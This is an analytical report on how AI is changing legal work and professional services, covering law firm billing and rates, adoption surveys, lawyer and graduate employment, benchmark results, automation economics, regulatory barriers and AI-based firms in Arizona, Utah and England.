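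This shift can itself raise the average rate at expensive firms. If a firm bills 100 hours at $1,200 and 100 hours at $800, its average rate is $1,000. If half of the $800 work goes to a cheaper firm, the average rises to about $1,067 even though no client pays more.

Zhang and colleagues' model shows how the firm might also raise its actual prices. If a premium firm charges everyone the same rate and doesn't use AI itself, its most profitable markup over cost is

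$$p - m = \frac{1}{\bar{\lambda}}$$

where $\bar{\lambda}$ is the average price sensitivity of the work it still has, measured as the share of hours it loses for each extra dollar on the rate. Suppose half of its hours have a sensitivity of 0.125% and half 0.25%. The average is 0.1875%, and the best markup is about $533 an hour. If AI helps a cheaper firm win half of the more sensitive hours, the average falls to about 0.167% and the best markup rises to $600. The premium firm charges more because the clients who would have objected have left.

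These two effects could explain the pattern in the data, but so could a surge in demand unrelated to AI. Thomson Reuters credits tariffs, regulatory upheaval and private equity deals for much of the growth in 2025. Zhang and colleagues say they can't separate a changing mix of work from higher prices for the same work in their data.

#### The price of a matter

Hourly rates are a poor guide to what clients pay for a finished piece of work. If a firm raises its rate by 7.3% but AI cuts the hours on a contract by 20%, the client pays about 14% less. Knowing whether AI has made legal services cheaper would require prices for comparable matters over time, which the published averages don't provide.

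Shifts of work between law firms also don't show whether companies are using fewer firms. A company that sends its routine leases to a midsize firm and keeps its merger work at a premium one may end up using more firms than before.

#### Billing by the hour

About 90% of legal spending still goes through standard hourly billing, according to Thomson Reuters, so law firms have a weak incentive to save time. Above the Law, a legal news site, calculated that a lawyer who charges $300 an hour and bills six to ten fewer hours a week because of AI would bring in $86,000 to $144,000 less per year, unless new work replaced those hours.

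More than 70% of firms in a Best Law Firms survey offered alternatives to hourly billing, according to *Clients Want the AI Future Now. Are Firms Dragging Their Feet?* These were mostly flat fees, which firms typically use for routine matters. Hybrid fees, which combine hourly billing with a flat, capped or contingent fee, are becoming more common, but Best Law Firms' *Law Firms Embrace AFAs, But Clients Want More Flexibility* reports that only a third of the firms with alternative fees use them. The 70% and the 90% are compatible because a firm can offer a flat fee for a simple will and bill everything else by the hour.

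Clients share some of the responsibility. In Thomson Reuters' interviews, corporate legal departments said they want firms to propose new ways of billing, while firms complained that clients convert every proposal back into an hourly rate. More than 80% of senior corporate lawyers don't require their outside firms to use AI, and most clients don't know whether or how their firms use it.

Hourly billing can also hide the first hours that AI saves. Firms collect only about 85.6% of the value of associates' work, because they write off hours that clients won't pay for. If AI removes those unpaid hours first, a firm could cut associates' time by up to about 14% without losing revenue. The experiments with law students found time savings of 12% to 37% on most tasks, so the smallest savings would fall within that limit.

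### How many firms use AI

Best Lawyers, which ranks law firms, runs one of the largest surveys of AI adoption by law firms. Its *Best Law Firms Announces 2027 U.S. Rankings* (November 5, 2026) reported that AI implementation had more than doubled. According to *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* (Blake, 2026), 28% of firms with 20 or more lawyers said they had fully implemented generative AI across several practice areas, up from 11% a year earlier. Among firms with 150 or more lawyers, the share rose from 23% to 56%.

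The survey's 5,753 responses aren't a random sample of US law firms. According to Best Law Firms, only firms with at least one lawyer on Best Lawyers' own list can take part. These firms also want a good ranking, which may tempt them to present themselves as modern. The share of the largest firms with clear policies on using AI for clients rose from 19% to 95% in one year. The increase could be real, or it could reflect a change in the question or the mix of respondents.

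"Fully implemented" also describes the tools a firm has provided, not how much work lawyers do with them. *Harvey's strategic evolution*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, reports that Allen & Overy (now A&O Shearman) gave Harvey's software to 3,500 lawyers in a single top-down deal. A rollout like that could count as full implementation even if half the lawyers never opened the program.

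Other surveys also find wide adoption. *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that all 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that gave Bloomberg Law a breakdown of their technology said they used legal AI tools in 2025. SurePoint found that 63% of mid-sized firms had formally adopted generative AI, most often Microsoft Copilot. That is weaker evidence because SurePoint sells software to law firms and benefits if they believe their competitors are buying technology. *Legal Industry Reaches AI Tipping Point* (LawNext, 2026) notes that 81% of firm leaders in the same survey reported internal concern about AI's reliability.

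Adoption is also uneven among the large firms. Zhang and colleagues compared 41 firms' finances with ratings that draw on associates' assessments of how well each firm had integrated AI. The top-rated firms earned an average of $1.30 million per lawyer, while the lowest-rated firms earned $1.61 million. This fits their theory that firms competing on price have more reason to adopt AI, but the correlation is weak (0.32).

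#### What lawyers say they gain

Lawyers report smaller gains than the adoption figures might suggest. In the *Survey of Law Firm Attorneys*, from a market-research publisher, about 67% of lawyers said AI had made them more productive, most commonly by 5% to 10%. But 58% said their billable hours were largely unchanged, and two-thirds saw no effect on their firm's profits. In the Best Lawyers survey, 25% of the firms that used AI and answered the question reported fewer billable hours on certain tasks.

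Workers in other fields report small time savings too. Artificial Lawyer's *AI Gains Slim for Most Staff, Is Legal Different?* (2026) reports the finance, banking and insurance results from Deloitte's survey of 25,000 UK employees. Only 10% saved more than five hours a week, and over a third used AI without saving any time. The survey has no separate figure for law. Artificial Lawyer argues that lawyers should gain more because nearly all their work is text, which is plausible but remains a prediction.

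The legal training company BARBRI interviewed ten leaders at nine law firms and found that almost none of the firms had a reliable way to measure what AI tools had changed, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw Spent a Fortune on AI. It Still Bills by the Hour* (2026). The sample is very small, and BARBRI would like these firms to buy its training.

### Jobs for lawyers, paralegals and new graduates

#### Lawyers

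Law firms in Thomson Reuters' sample increased their lawyer headcount by 2.9% in 2025, the third year of historically strong hiring. Billable hours grew 1.9%, so hours per lawyer fell by about 1%. That could be an early sign that AI is saving time, but hours per lawyer would also fall if firms were hiring ahead of expected demand.

Census data up to 2024 show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that law firms employed 4.1% more lawyers than their 2010–2019 trend would predict. In-house employment was 13.6% below its trend, but that trend was steep, at about 5.5% growth a year. The shortfall was already 10.9% in 2022, and ChatGPT only came out that November, so it can't have caused most of the gap.

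AI is also creating legal work. Large US firms' revenue rose 12.4% in the first half of 2026, partly because of AI-related matters (LawFuel, *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026*, 2026). *Kirkland leads for data centre recruitment* (Peacock, 2026) reports that experienced lawyers' moves between US firms had reached a new peak by October, and that moves involving data-center expertise were on course for more than three times their 2020 level. Total legal employment could therefore hold steady even if AI reduced the need for lawyers in other areas.

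#### Paralegals

Paralegals spend more of their time than lawyers on organizing files and preparing documents, so we might expect AI to affect them first. Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison of industries for in-house paralegals and estimated a relationship with AI use of almost exactly zero. The estimate is imprecise, though, and is consistent with anything from about 17% fewer paralegals to 19% more for a ten-point rise in AI use. The comparison also leaves out paralegals at law firms, where billing works differently.

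Thomson Reuters reports that law firms' spending on support staff rose by over 6% in 2025. That makes large cuts to support staff unlikely, but the figure doesn't separate paralegals from other staff, or pay rises from hiring.

#### New graduates and junior associates

The law school class of 2025 found about 2,700 fewer jobs than the class before it, according to *Strong Entry-Level Legal Employment Persists*, from the National Association for Law Placement (NALP). Private practice accounted for more than 940 of the lost positions, according to NALP's *Employment for the Class of 2025* (2026). These figures alone do not show whether AI contributed to the decline.

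Leipold explains in *The Job Market for New Law Grads* that the number of jobs for new law graduates fell because the class was smaller. Yona reports that 92.8% of the class had jobs, close to the record 93.4% of 2024, and that a record 84.6% had full-time, long-term jobs that required or anticipated bar admission.

Holloran Center's *Continuing Strong Employment Outcomes for the Class of 2025* reports that the number of graduates at 185 law schools fell from 37,662 in 2024 to 34,928 in 2025, while the number in full-time, long-term jobs that require passing the bar exam fell from 30,934 to 29,218. If the same share of graduates had found such jobs as in 2024, the number would have fallen to about 28,700. By this rough estimate, the smaller class explains the whole decline, and about 500 more graduates found these jobs than expected.

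The loss in private practice looks similar, since private practice employed a larger share of the class than in 2024. NALP also reports a sharp drop in hiring by the federal government and public-interest employers, which disruption in federal hiring is more likely to have caused than AI. But NALP notes that falls in private practice hiring as large as this one are rare. One came in 2015, when firms changed how they hired in response to new technology and competition from other legal service providers.

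The employment rate also counts any job a graduate takes, so it could stay high while firms offered worse jobs. The record share of jobs that require bar admission makes that less likely for this class.

### Comparing practices where AI does better and worse

If AI were reducing legal work, hours should fall most in the areas where models do best. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing billable hours at large firms with Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores on Harvey's benchmark.

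| Practice | Share of criteria the model met | Hours in 2022 (2019 = 100) | Change in hours, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent litigation | 85.7% | 88 | −2.7% |
| Patent prosecution | 85.7% | 97 | −0.1% |
| Tax | 83.9% | 95 | −2.8% |
| Litigation | 82.4% | 99 | +8.8% |
| Bankruptcy | 81.9% | 86 | +4.3% |
| Corporate | 81.3% | 105 | +3.5% |
| Labor and employment | 80.9% | 100 | +5.3% |
| Real estate | 80.2% | 104 | −1.6% |

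Hours fell in the three practices where the model did best and rose in four of the other five, but AI may not be the cause. Patent and tax work had already shrunk by 2022, before generative AI was widely available. The correlation between model scores and hours is also stronger for 2022 (−0.65) than for the change since then (−0.36).

The test is also weak. Scores differ by only 5.5 points between the best and worst practices, so AI may be about equally useful in all of them. The order also depends on the benchmark, since real estate comes last here but models scored highest on commercial leases in micro1's contract review test. With only eight practices, neither correlation can establish much. Tax hours also recovered in 2026.

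This evidence does not show that AI caused any of the changes in lawyers' employment or hours. Among the changes in these data, the case that AI had an effect is fairly strong only for the rise in self-representation.

### Why adoption is ahead of reliability

The adoption figures seem hard to reconcile with the benchmarks. More than half of large firms say they have fully implemented AI, but in November the best agent met every requirement on only about 27% of Harvey's tasks, and workers in the MIT survey accepted about half of the legal answers without edits.

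A firm can benefit from an unreliable model, though, because lawyers can choose when to use it. If AI saves time on three of the ten kinds of work a lawyer does, it makes sense to use it every day for those three, however badly it does on the rest. As the earlier break-even table shows, even a 27% success rate saves time if review is quick, so a model can be useful to lawyers while being far too unreliable to automate their work. Leaders who worry about reliability can still buy the tools, provided that lawyers check the output.

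Marketing is another reason for firms to adopt AI. Blake reports that 43% of firms with 150 or more lawyers now make AI part of their pitch to clients, up from 23%. Clients haven't seen much benefit yet. In a Thomson Reuters survey covering 62 countries, 78% of corporate clients called quality improvements from AI very important or essential, but only 6% said that most of their providers delivered them.

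### Why employment can lag behind capability

Even when AI saves lawyers time, headcount can take years to fall. Suppose AI suits 30% of a lawyer's work and cuts the time spent on that part by 20%. The firm then needs 6% fewer hours for the same work. If demand grows by 1.9% a year, as it did in 2025, about three years of growth would cancel the saving. The firm would hire more slowly than it would without AI, but nobody would lose a job.

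Hiring schedules add a further delay. Large firms usually recruit students about two years before graduation, so they chose most of their class of 2025 hires in 2023, when GPT-4 was new. Offers made in 2026 mostly went to the class of 2028, whose employment results NALP would normally publish in August 2029. Firms can react sooner by cutting offers to other candidates or letting associates go.

The job figures are also older than the models in the benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues' Census data end in 2024, and the best score on Harvey's benchmark was still only 7% in May 2026. Employment in 2024 could reflect only what lawyers could do with that year's models, which were much weaker than today's.

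## What the legal evidence implies for automating professional services

Even if job statistics fully reflected the effects of today's models, they wouldn't match the benchmark scores, because benchmarks measure success on tasks and job statistics count whole jobs. A lawyer's job includes many tasks, and a model that drafts good contracts still doesn't interview the client or argue in court.

Suppose that text tasks take up a share *s* of a lawyer's hours, and that the lawyer can use a share *p* of the model's output on them. Before any checking, the model frees at most *sp* of the lawyer's hours. The amount of work the lawyer does per hour then rises by a factor of

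$$G = \frac{1}{1 - sp}$$

If text tasks take 40% of a lawyer's hours and half of the model's output is usable, the model frees at most 20% of the lawyer's hours. Work that used to take 40 hours then takes at least 32, so productivity rises by a factor of at most 1.25.

Checking shrinks this gain considerably. In the earlier example of a ten-hour task with a two-hour review, the task took 7.2 hours with AI at a 50% success rate. If AI saved the same share of time on 40% of a lawyer's hours, it would save about 11% of the total, for a productivity factor of 1.13. With a five-hour review, it would save nothing. Even a perfect model that needed no checking would free only 40% of the hours, for a factor of 1.67, because the other 60% would take as long as before.

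People often misread exposure scores as forecasts of job losses. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an article in Alex Imas's newsletter, gives the example of a dashboard by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy that ranked occupations by exposure. The dashboard spread quickly online as a list of threatened jobs, although its scores were a quick, model-generated measure of how digital each job is.

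### Cheaper work can mean more hours or fewer

A firm that needs fewer hours for each matter doesn't necessarily need fewer lawyers, since clients may buy more legal work if it gets cheaper. The price elasticity of demand, ε, measures how strongly they respond. If the firm passes the whole saving on to clients and the elasticity is constant, total hours change by a factor of

$$\frac{G^{\varepsilon}}{G} = G^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

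The numerator is the growth in work that clients buy, and the denominator is the growth in work per hour. With a productivity factor of 1.25, the price of a matter falls 20%, and the results are:

| Elasticity | Change in work bought | Change in hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% |
| 1.0 | +25% | 0% |
| 1.5 | +40% | +12% |

Firms may also keep part of the saving. If a firm raised its hourly rate by 7.3%, as the average US firm did in 2025, the price of the matter would fall by only 14%. Hours would then rise by less than 1% if the elasticity were 1.5 and fall by 14% if it were 0.5.

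Demand for legal services is probably more elastic for individuals than for large companies. A company is unlikely to buy a competitor just because the legal bill fell by a fifth. But according to the National Center for State Courts, millions of Americans face civil legal problems every year, mostly without a lawyer. Some of them would presumably pay for cheaper help.

Cheaper tools may also lead people to do the work themselves. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a person can hire a lawyer, go to court alone or drop the claim. Suppose a lawyer costs $5,000 and wins 80% of the time, while someone without a lawyer wins 40% of the time and spends effort worth $2,000 on the paperwork. Going alone is the best choice for claims worth between $5,000 and $7,500. If AI halves the effort, that range widens to between $2,500 and $10,000. Lawyers lose work only on the claims above $7,500, because people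 with claims below $5,000 would otherwise have dropped them.

### Whether AI takes the expert tasks

We also can't infer from fewer hours per matter how lawyers' pay will change. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the effect on pay depends on which tasks a technology removes from a job.

In their model, everyone in an occupation must be able to do all of its remaining tasks. If a machine takes over the simplest tasks, the remaining work is more demanding on average, so fewer people qualify for it, wages rise and employment falls. If it takes over the hardest tasks, more people can do the job, so employment rises and wages fall. Whether a task is expert depends on the occupation. Proofreading, for example, is an expert task for an editorial assistant but not for a professor.

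Their main example is two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Software took over basic bookkeeping and left bookkeepers and accounting clerks with the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their number in the US fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 after inflation. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as calculating prices, and kept the counting and stocking. Their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

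Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations. They measured expertise by how specialized the words in each task description were, then compared the tasks in 1977 with those in 2018. In a later essay, *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), they report that wages rose 18% when an occupation's expertise requirements rose one standard deviation. The number of tasks had a separate effect, and occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink.

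Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for the fall in the number of accounting clerks. Each clerk may have become so productive that employers needed fewer clerks to do all the bookkeeping they wanted. Their model rules this out by assuming that the elasticity of demand is above one. The distinction matters for law because the same fall in employment could come from a shortage of qualified people or a shortage of work, and only the first would push up pay.

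More recently, Klein Teeselink and Carey analyzed hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Postings fell by 6.1% on average in occupations with many tasks exposed to AI, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). Wages tended to rise where AI could do the less skilled parts of the job and fall where it could do the specialized parts. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) summarizes the finding as showing that only automation of the expert parts predicts job losses. That is hard to reconcile with Autor and Thompson's result that such automation raises employment. Both could be right, because job postings over a few years measure something different from employment over four decades.

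#### Applying this to law

Research memos and first drafts are supporting work for a partner but the main expert work of a new associate. Autor and Thompson expect AI to make senior software engineers more valuable by taking over routine code, and to lower entry-level wages because writing that code was the juniors' main contribution. If law follows this pattern, partners would become more valuable and new associates' pay could fall.

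The benchmarks only partly support the idea that the most expert legal work is safer from automation. Models had particular trouble when legal authorities conflicted, which fits this idea. But on Harvey's benchmark, GPT-5.5 failed much more often because it missed facts or got numbers wrong than because it misused a legal rule. Firms give the patient work of catching such errors to juniors. If a model reasons well about law but gets dates wrong, firms could need more people to check its work carefully and fewer to do legal analysis, at least for a while.

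Firms also need a way to train future partners. If associates no longer write first drafts, each firm has little reason to pay for their training, because they can take their skills elsewhere. Autor and Thompson expect institutions such as apprenticeships and legal clerkships to provide this training if trained people are valuable enough.

### The least reliable step limits the service

The calculation of freed hours treats each task as separate, but a mistake in one legal task can ruin the others. The economist Michael Kremer described this kind of production in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In his model, the quality of the final product is the quality of every step multiplied together.

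Suppose a legal matter has five steps, and the chance of getting a step right is 99% for each of the first four and 80% for the fifth. All five go right 77% of the time. Perfecting the first four raises this only to 80%. A firm would do better to put its best people on the fifth step, so automating the others makes those people more valuable.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this to AI. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, and the quality of each depends on the time it gets. If a machine takes over some of them, the worker has more time for the rest. With *n* tasks, *h* hours and *k* automated tasks of quality θ, output changes from

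$$\left(\frac{ah}{n}\right)^{n} \quad \text{to} \quad \theta^{k}\left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

where *a* is the quality the worker produces per hour on a task. Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours on each of four tasks. If AI takes over one, the other three get about 13.3 hours each, and each improves by a third. Together they raise output by a factor of 2.37, so the firm gains even if the AI does its task only 42% as well as the lawyer did.

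That figure assumes that a third more time makes the work a third better, which seems generous for a client call. If quality rises only with the square root of time, the AI has to reach 65% of the lawyer's quality. The basic effect remains, though, and it is why Gans and Goldfarb think exposure indexes overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another.

Jobs with few tasks get less protection from this effect. The article in Imas's newsletter compares a management consultant, who does at least seven or eight connected tasks, with a long-haul truck driver, who mainly drives. A company that automates one of a worker's 20 tasks still needs the worker, but it has more reason to pay for technology that automates a job's only task because it then saves the whole salary. By this logic, title examiners are at greater risk than trial lawyers, though both are in the Legal job family.

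#### Smooth progress can lead to sudden adoption

The O-ring argument also makes the MIT survey less reassuring. Mertens and colleagues found that models improve gradually, but *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows how firms might still adopt them abruptly. A firm gains more from automating a step if AI can also do the adjacent steps, since the firm can then hand over the whole chain at once.

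For example, suppose that finding the law, drafting and checking citations each take 1.5 hours by hand, and that each handover to the AI takes an hour of prompting and checking. A lawyer who hands over all three steps at once spends one hour prompting and checking instead of three, but has to redo everything if any step fails. If the AI gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the lawyer saves 4.5*p*<sup>3</sup> − 1 hours on average. At 60% reliability per step there is no saving, at 80% the lawyer saves 1.3 hours, and at 90% about 2.3. As reliability improves, a firm could therefore sensibly ignore the AI for years and then start using it for all three steps within months.

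A reader's comment on the Imas article draws the same lesson for workers. People in jobs with many connected tasks may become steadily more valuable until AI can do the last few tasks, and then lose their jobs quickly.

### Barriers that better models don't remove

Some barriers to automating legal work come from law and regulation, so better models would lower them only if the rules changed.

Every US state restricts the unauthorized practice of law, which generally means that only licensed lawyers may give legal advice or represent others. A company whose chatbot tells a tenant how to answer an eviction notice may be breaking these rules even if the advice is excellent. One option in the NCSC's white paper is to narrow the definition to cover only people who present themselves as lawyers. Companies could then sell tools that give legal help outside the courtroom, as long as they didn't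 claim to be attorneys.

Restrictions on law firm ownership are a separate obstacle to automation. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.4 prohibits lawyers from sharing fees with nonlawyers and prohibits nonlawyers from owning law firms. In most states, an AI company therefore can't hire a few lawyers, build a legal service around its own software and sell it to the public. It has to sell the software to law firms, which mostly bill by the hour.

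A person is still liable even where the rules on ownership are looser. In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to New Law Journal. It warned the profession that individuals are responsible for their work whether or not they used AI. In the English case *Munir*, the judgment warned that failing to supervise the use of AI would probably lead to a referral to the regulator, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*.

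Confidentiality is a barrier because clients decide what their lawyers may do with their documents. Slaughter and May also reports that, under *Munir*, uploading confidential documents to open-source AI tools should lead to a referral to the UK's data protection regulator. Zhang and colleagues model the client's decision by supposing that AI brings a fixed benefit *b*, while the expected loss from errors and leaks is a share ρ of the matter's value *v*. The client allows AI if

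$$v \le \frac{b}{\rho}$$

If the benefit of using AI is $5,000 and the expected loss is 0.5% of the matter's value, the client allows AI on matters worth up to $1 million. If better models cut the expected loss to 0.1%, the limit rises to $5 million. So clients would keep AI off the largest deals longest, and those deals are the most likely to go to expensive firms. This may help explain why firms with higher revenue per lawyer had integrated AI less in Zhang and colleagues' data.

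Fitting a model to a firm's own files and software also costs money. Mertens and colleagues expect these "last-mile" costs to hold back smaller firms in particular. If connecting a model to the document system costs $300,000, that is $600 per lawyer at a firm of 500 lawyers but $30,000 at a firm of ten. Vendors can spread this cost over many customers, so this barrier should fall faster than the legal ones.

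### AI-based firms in Arizona, Utah, and England and Wales

A few regulators have relaxed these rules, and the firms they approved show what services built around AI look like in practice.

#### Arizona

In 2020, Arizona ended its restrictions on who may own law firms and share fees with lawyers, according to Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025). By April 2026 it had approved more than 150 applications, The Washington Times (2026) reported. KPMG, the accounting company, owns one of the new firms and advertises AI-powered legal services. The legal AI startup Eudia owns another, Eudia Counsel, which got approval in June 2025, according to Law360's *Legal AI Startup Eudia Launches Law Firm In Arizona*.

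The evidence on harm to clients is mixed. The *Arizona Republic* found that 10% of the licensed firms had faced accusations of mishandling cases, misleading clients or defrauding consumers. Stanford researchers had found only two firms with disciplinary proceedings. These findings are compatible, since an accusation isn't proof and regulators may have been slow to act. Most of the criticism concerns investors and mass advertising for injury claims, so it is little evidence of how well AI does the legal work.

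Arizona has since tightened the program. From March 2026, these firms must serve some people in Arizona and provide legal services themselves instead of only referring clients to other lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business* (2026). California and Illinois passed laws against sharing fees with such firms, and in October 2026 Tennessee decided not to allow outside owners, as O'Brien (2026) reported, but Washington State's bar association has approved a pilot program.

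#### Utah

Utah's regulatory sandbox allows more, because approved companies can get waivers from the rules on unauthorized practice as well as those on ownership. But a report to the Utah Courts (2026) found that the state had approved no services that ran without lawyers, and that few participants had used advanced AI for core legal decisions without a lawyer's involvement. Superlegal, an AI company authorized under the program, describes human oversight as part of its service. Utah has also narrowed the program by adding more vetting and focusing more on people who can't afford lawyers.

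#### England and Wales

England and Wales already allowed outside ownership of law firms, and their regulator, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), has approved the two firms that depend most on AI. In May 2025 it authorized Garfield.Law to help businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. The client has to approve every step, the system can't suggest case law, named solicitors are accountable for whatever it produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

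The last condition addresses invented and misread cases, which were among the most persistent errors in the evidence on legal research. The regulator approved a service that omits the least reliable step, citing cases, rather than waiting for models to become reliable at it. This was possible because claims for unpaid invoices rarely depend on precedent, which is true of few other areas of law.

In 2026, Garfield won a trial for a client who recovered £7,000 and reportedly paid about £400 in fees, according to Legal Cheek. Its system handled document disclosure, witness statements and trial preparation, and a human barrister argued the case. The losing side had hired a solicitor and a barrister, so the cheap claim led to paid work for opposing lawyers.

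The regulator authorized a second firm, LawFairy, in February 2026. Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, reports that the firm assesses visas and routes to citizenship. It applies fixed rules where eligibility depends on objective criteria, and flags cases for human input when they require judgment. Garfield also puts a rule-based system in control of its language model, so neither firm is good evidence that a language model can practice law alone. The two firms do suggest that companies can automate narrow services now if they combine several kinds of software and choose work with clear rules.

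### How far the legal results apply to other professions

Accounting, consulting, engineering and finance also produce mostly documents and calculations, and models did slightly better on work in these fields than on legal work in the MIT survey. The professions differ more in how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The last column of the table shows the predicted change in the success rate when a task takes ten times as long, starting from each family's average.

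| Job family | Average task (hours) | Slope | Change for a task ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 10.1 | 0.07 | +2 points (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Business and financial operations | 13.7 | −0.18 | −4 points |
| Management | 16.8 | −0.28 | −7 points |
| Computer and mathematical | 20.2 | −0.29 | −7 points |
| Architecture and engineering | 21.3 | −0.34 | −8 points |

Accountants and management consultants both belong to business and financial operations. The slope may be steeper in engineering because more steps depend on earlier ones. For example, a wrong load on one beam affects the size of the column beneath it. Models may therefore do worse on large engineering jobs than their average score suggests.

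#### The cost of checking

Professions with similar success rates can save very different amounts of time. On a ten-hour task with a 55.6% success rate, the average for business and financial operations, the model saves about 20 minutes if prompting takes 12 minutes and review takes five hours. If review takes one hour, it saves more than four hours.

Parts of accounting are probably close to the one-hour case. When an accountant reconciles a company's records with its bank statements, any difference shows that something needs explaining. A computer can run software tests in seconds, and an engineer can run a simulation to check whether a design carries its load, but no comparable check exists for a legal memo.

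These checks miss some errors. If a bookkeeper records a $10,000 repair as new equipment, the accounts still balance, but the company's profit is too high. A program can pass every test and still do the wrong thing in a situation that nobody tested. These professions therefore have an advantage over law in checking arithmetic and consistency, but a much smaller one in checking judgment.

Consulting resembles law more closely, since a strategy report has no total that must agree with another document. In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte, one of the world's largest professional firms, would refund part of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's reviewers missed the errors, and an academic outside the firm found them. This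 is the same failure as in the court cases about invented citations. This one case doesn't show how common such errors are in consultants' reports.

#### Who has to sign

In the United States, a licensed accountant has to sign the opinion on a public company's accounts, and a licensed engineer has to seal the plans for many buildings. Both face consequences if the work is wrong, much like a lawyer who signs a brief. But most bookkeeping, financial analysis and internal engineering work doesn't need a signature or seal.

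Consultants don't need a license, and no rule stops a software company from selling strategy advice. AI might therefore take over consulting work faster than legal work, even though consulting reports are about as hard to check as legal work. Mercor's November leaderboard is consistent with this, since its top score was higher in consulting than in law. But clients often hire consultants for an outside opinion they can show to a board, or for help persuading managers to accept a change, and a better report doesn't replace either.

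### How fast automation could come

Researchers disagree about the pace of automation partly because some forecast what models will be able to do, while others forecast what firms will do with them.

#### Years to adapt

Mertens and colleagues think workers, firms and governments have several years to prepare. If AI improves as gradually as their survey suggests, people should see the change coming. Extending the trend past 2030, they estimate that models could reach near-perfect success rates for work of average quality by 2035. They expect that in many jobs AI will do some tasks and people the rest.

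Their view still gives lawyers some reason to worry, because if models improve across all text-based work at once, a lawyer can't escape automation by moving to another kind that AI currently does badly. Firms might also adopt AI less gradually than models improve, as in the chain example above.

Autor and Thompson are also confident that most adults in 2030 will work in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less certain about 2040 and 2050.

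#### Much faster replacement

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, expects much faster progress. Its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

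Their main reason is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading lab. If AI helps build better AI, future progress will be faster than the trend measured in 2024 and 2025. Mertens and colleagues treat the same trend as an upper bound because they think progress may slow. This is the main disagreement between the two groups, and 2025 data on legal tasks can't settle it.

Recent forecasting errors favor the faster view. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) and the public underestimated progress the most, but AI experts underestimated it too. Todd had predicted that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

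This may not apply as well to law, because computers can check mathematical answers, which makes it easier to train models on mathematics than on legal advice. But Todd also found that superforecasters underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies had passed that by July. Revenue measures what customers pay for, so the forecasters underestimated how fast customers would adopt AI as well as how fast it would improve. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, however, so picking the fastest forecast wouldn't have worked either.

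Even if the AI Futures Project is right about capabilities, legal employment wouldn't necessarily collapse in 2028. An AI that outperforms every lawyer would still need permission to practice, and it couldn't own a firm in most US states. Companies could use it more freely in their own legal departments, where they are both the client and the employer, so the first large effects might appear there.

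#### Lasting demand for accountable people

Many lawyers expect clients to keep paying for a person who takes responsibility. Daniel Lundqvist, a Swedish lawyer quoted by Thomas, predicts that AI providers will handle routine, high-volume work and traditional firms will handle complex matters. Lundqvist argues that trust and reassurance are hard to automate. Clients also have a practical reason to want a responsible professional, because they can complain to a regulator or claim on the firm's insurance if the advice is bad. Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs an International Bar Association group on AI, doubts that existing complaints systems are ready for disputes in which no individual lawyer exercised any judgment.

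Philip Young, the co-founder of Garfield, doubts the value of human review. He says lawyers change the system's output comparatively rarely, and that the human reviewer may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". That could be true for simple debt claims. But a reviewer who seldom changes anything may also have stopped reading closely, and Young's company has an interest in cutting the cost of review.

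Chess gives some support to Young's view. Autor and Thompson point out that teams of a human and a computer briefly beat either one alone, until computers improved so much that the human no longer helped. Unlike much professional work, though, chess has a clear winner, and nobody needs to be held legally liable for a computer's mistakes.

Demand for accountability also doesn't guarantee many jobs. Suppose a solicitor works 1,600 hours a year and spends an hour checking each debt claim that an AI system prepares. That solicitor can take responsibility for 1,600 claims a year. If the system becomes reliable enough for a ten-minute check, the number rises to 9,600. A named person would still have to answer for the work, but the firm would need fewer solicitors unless the number of claims grew sixfold.
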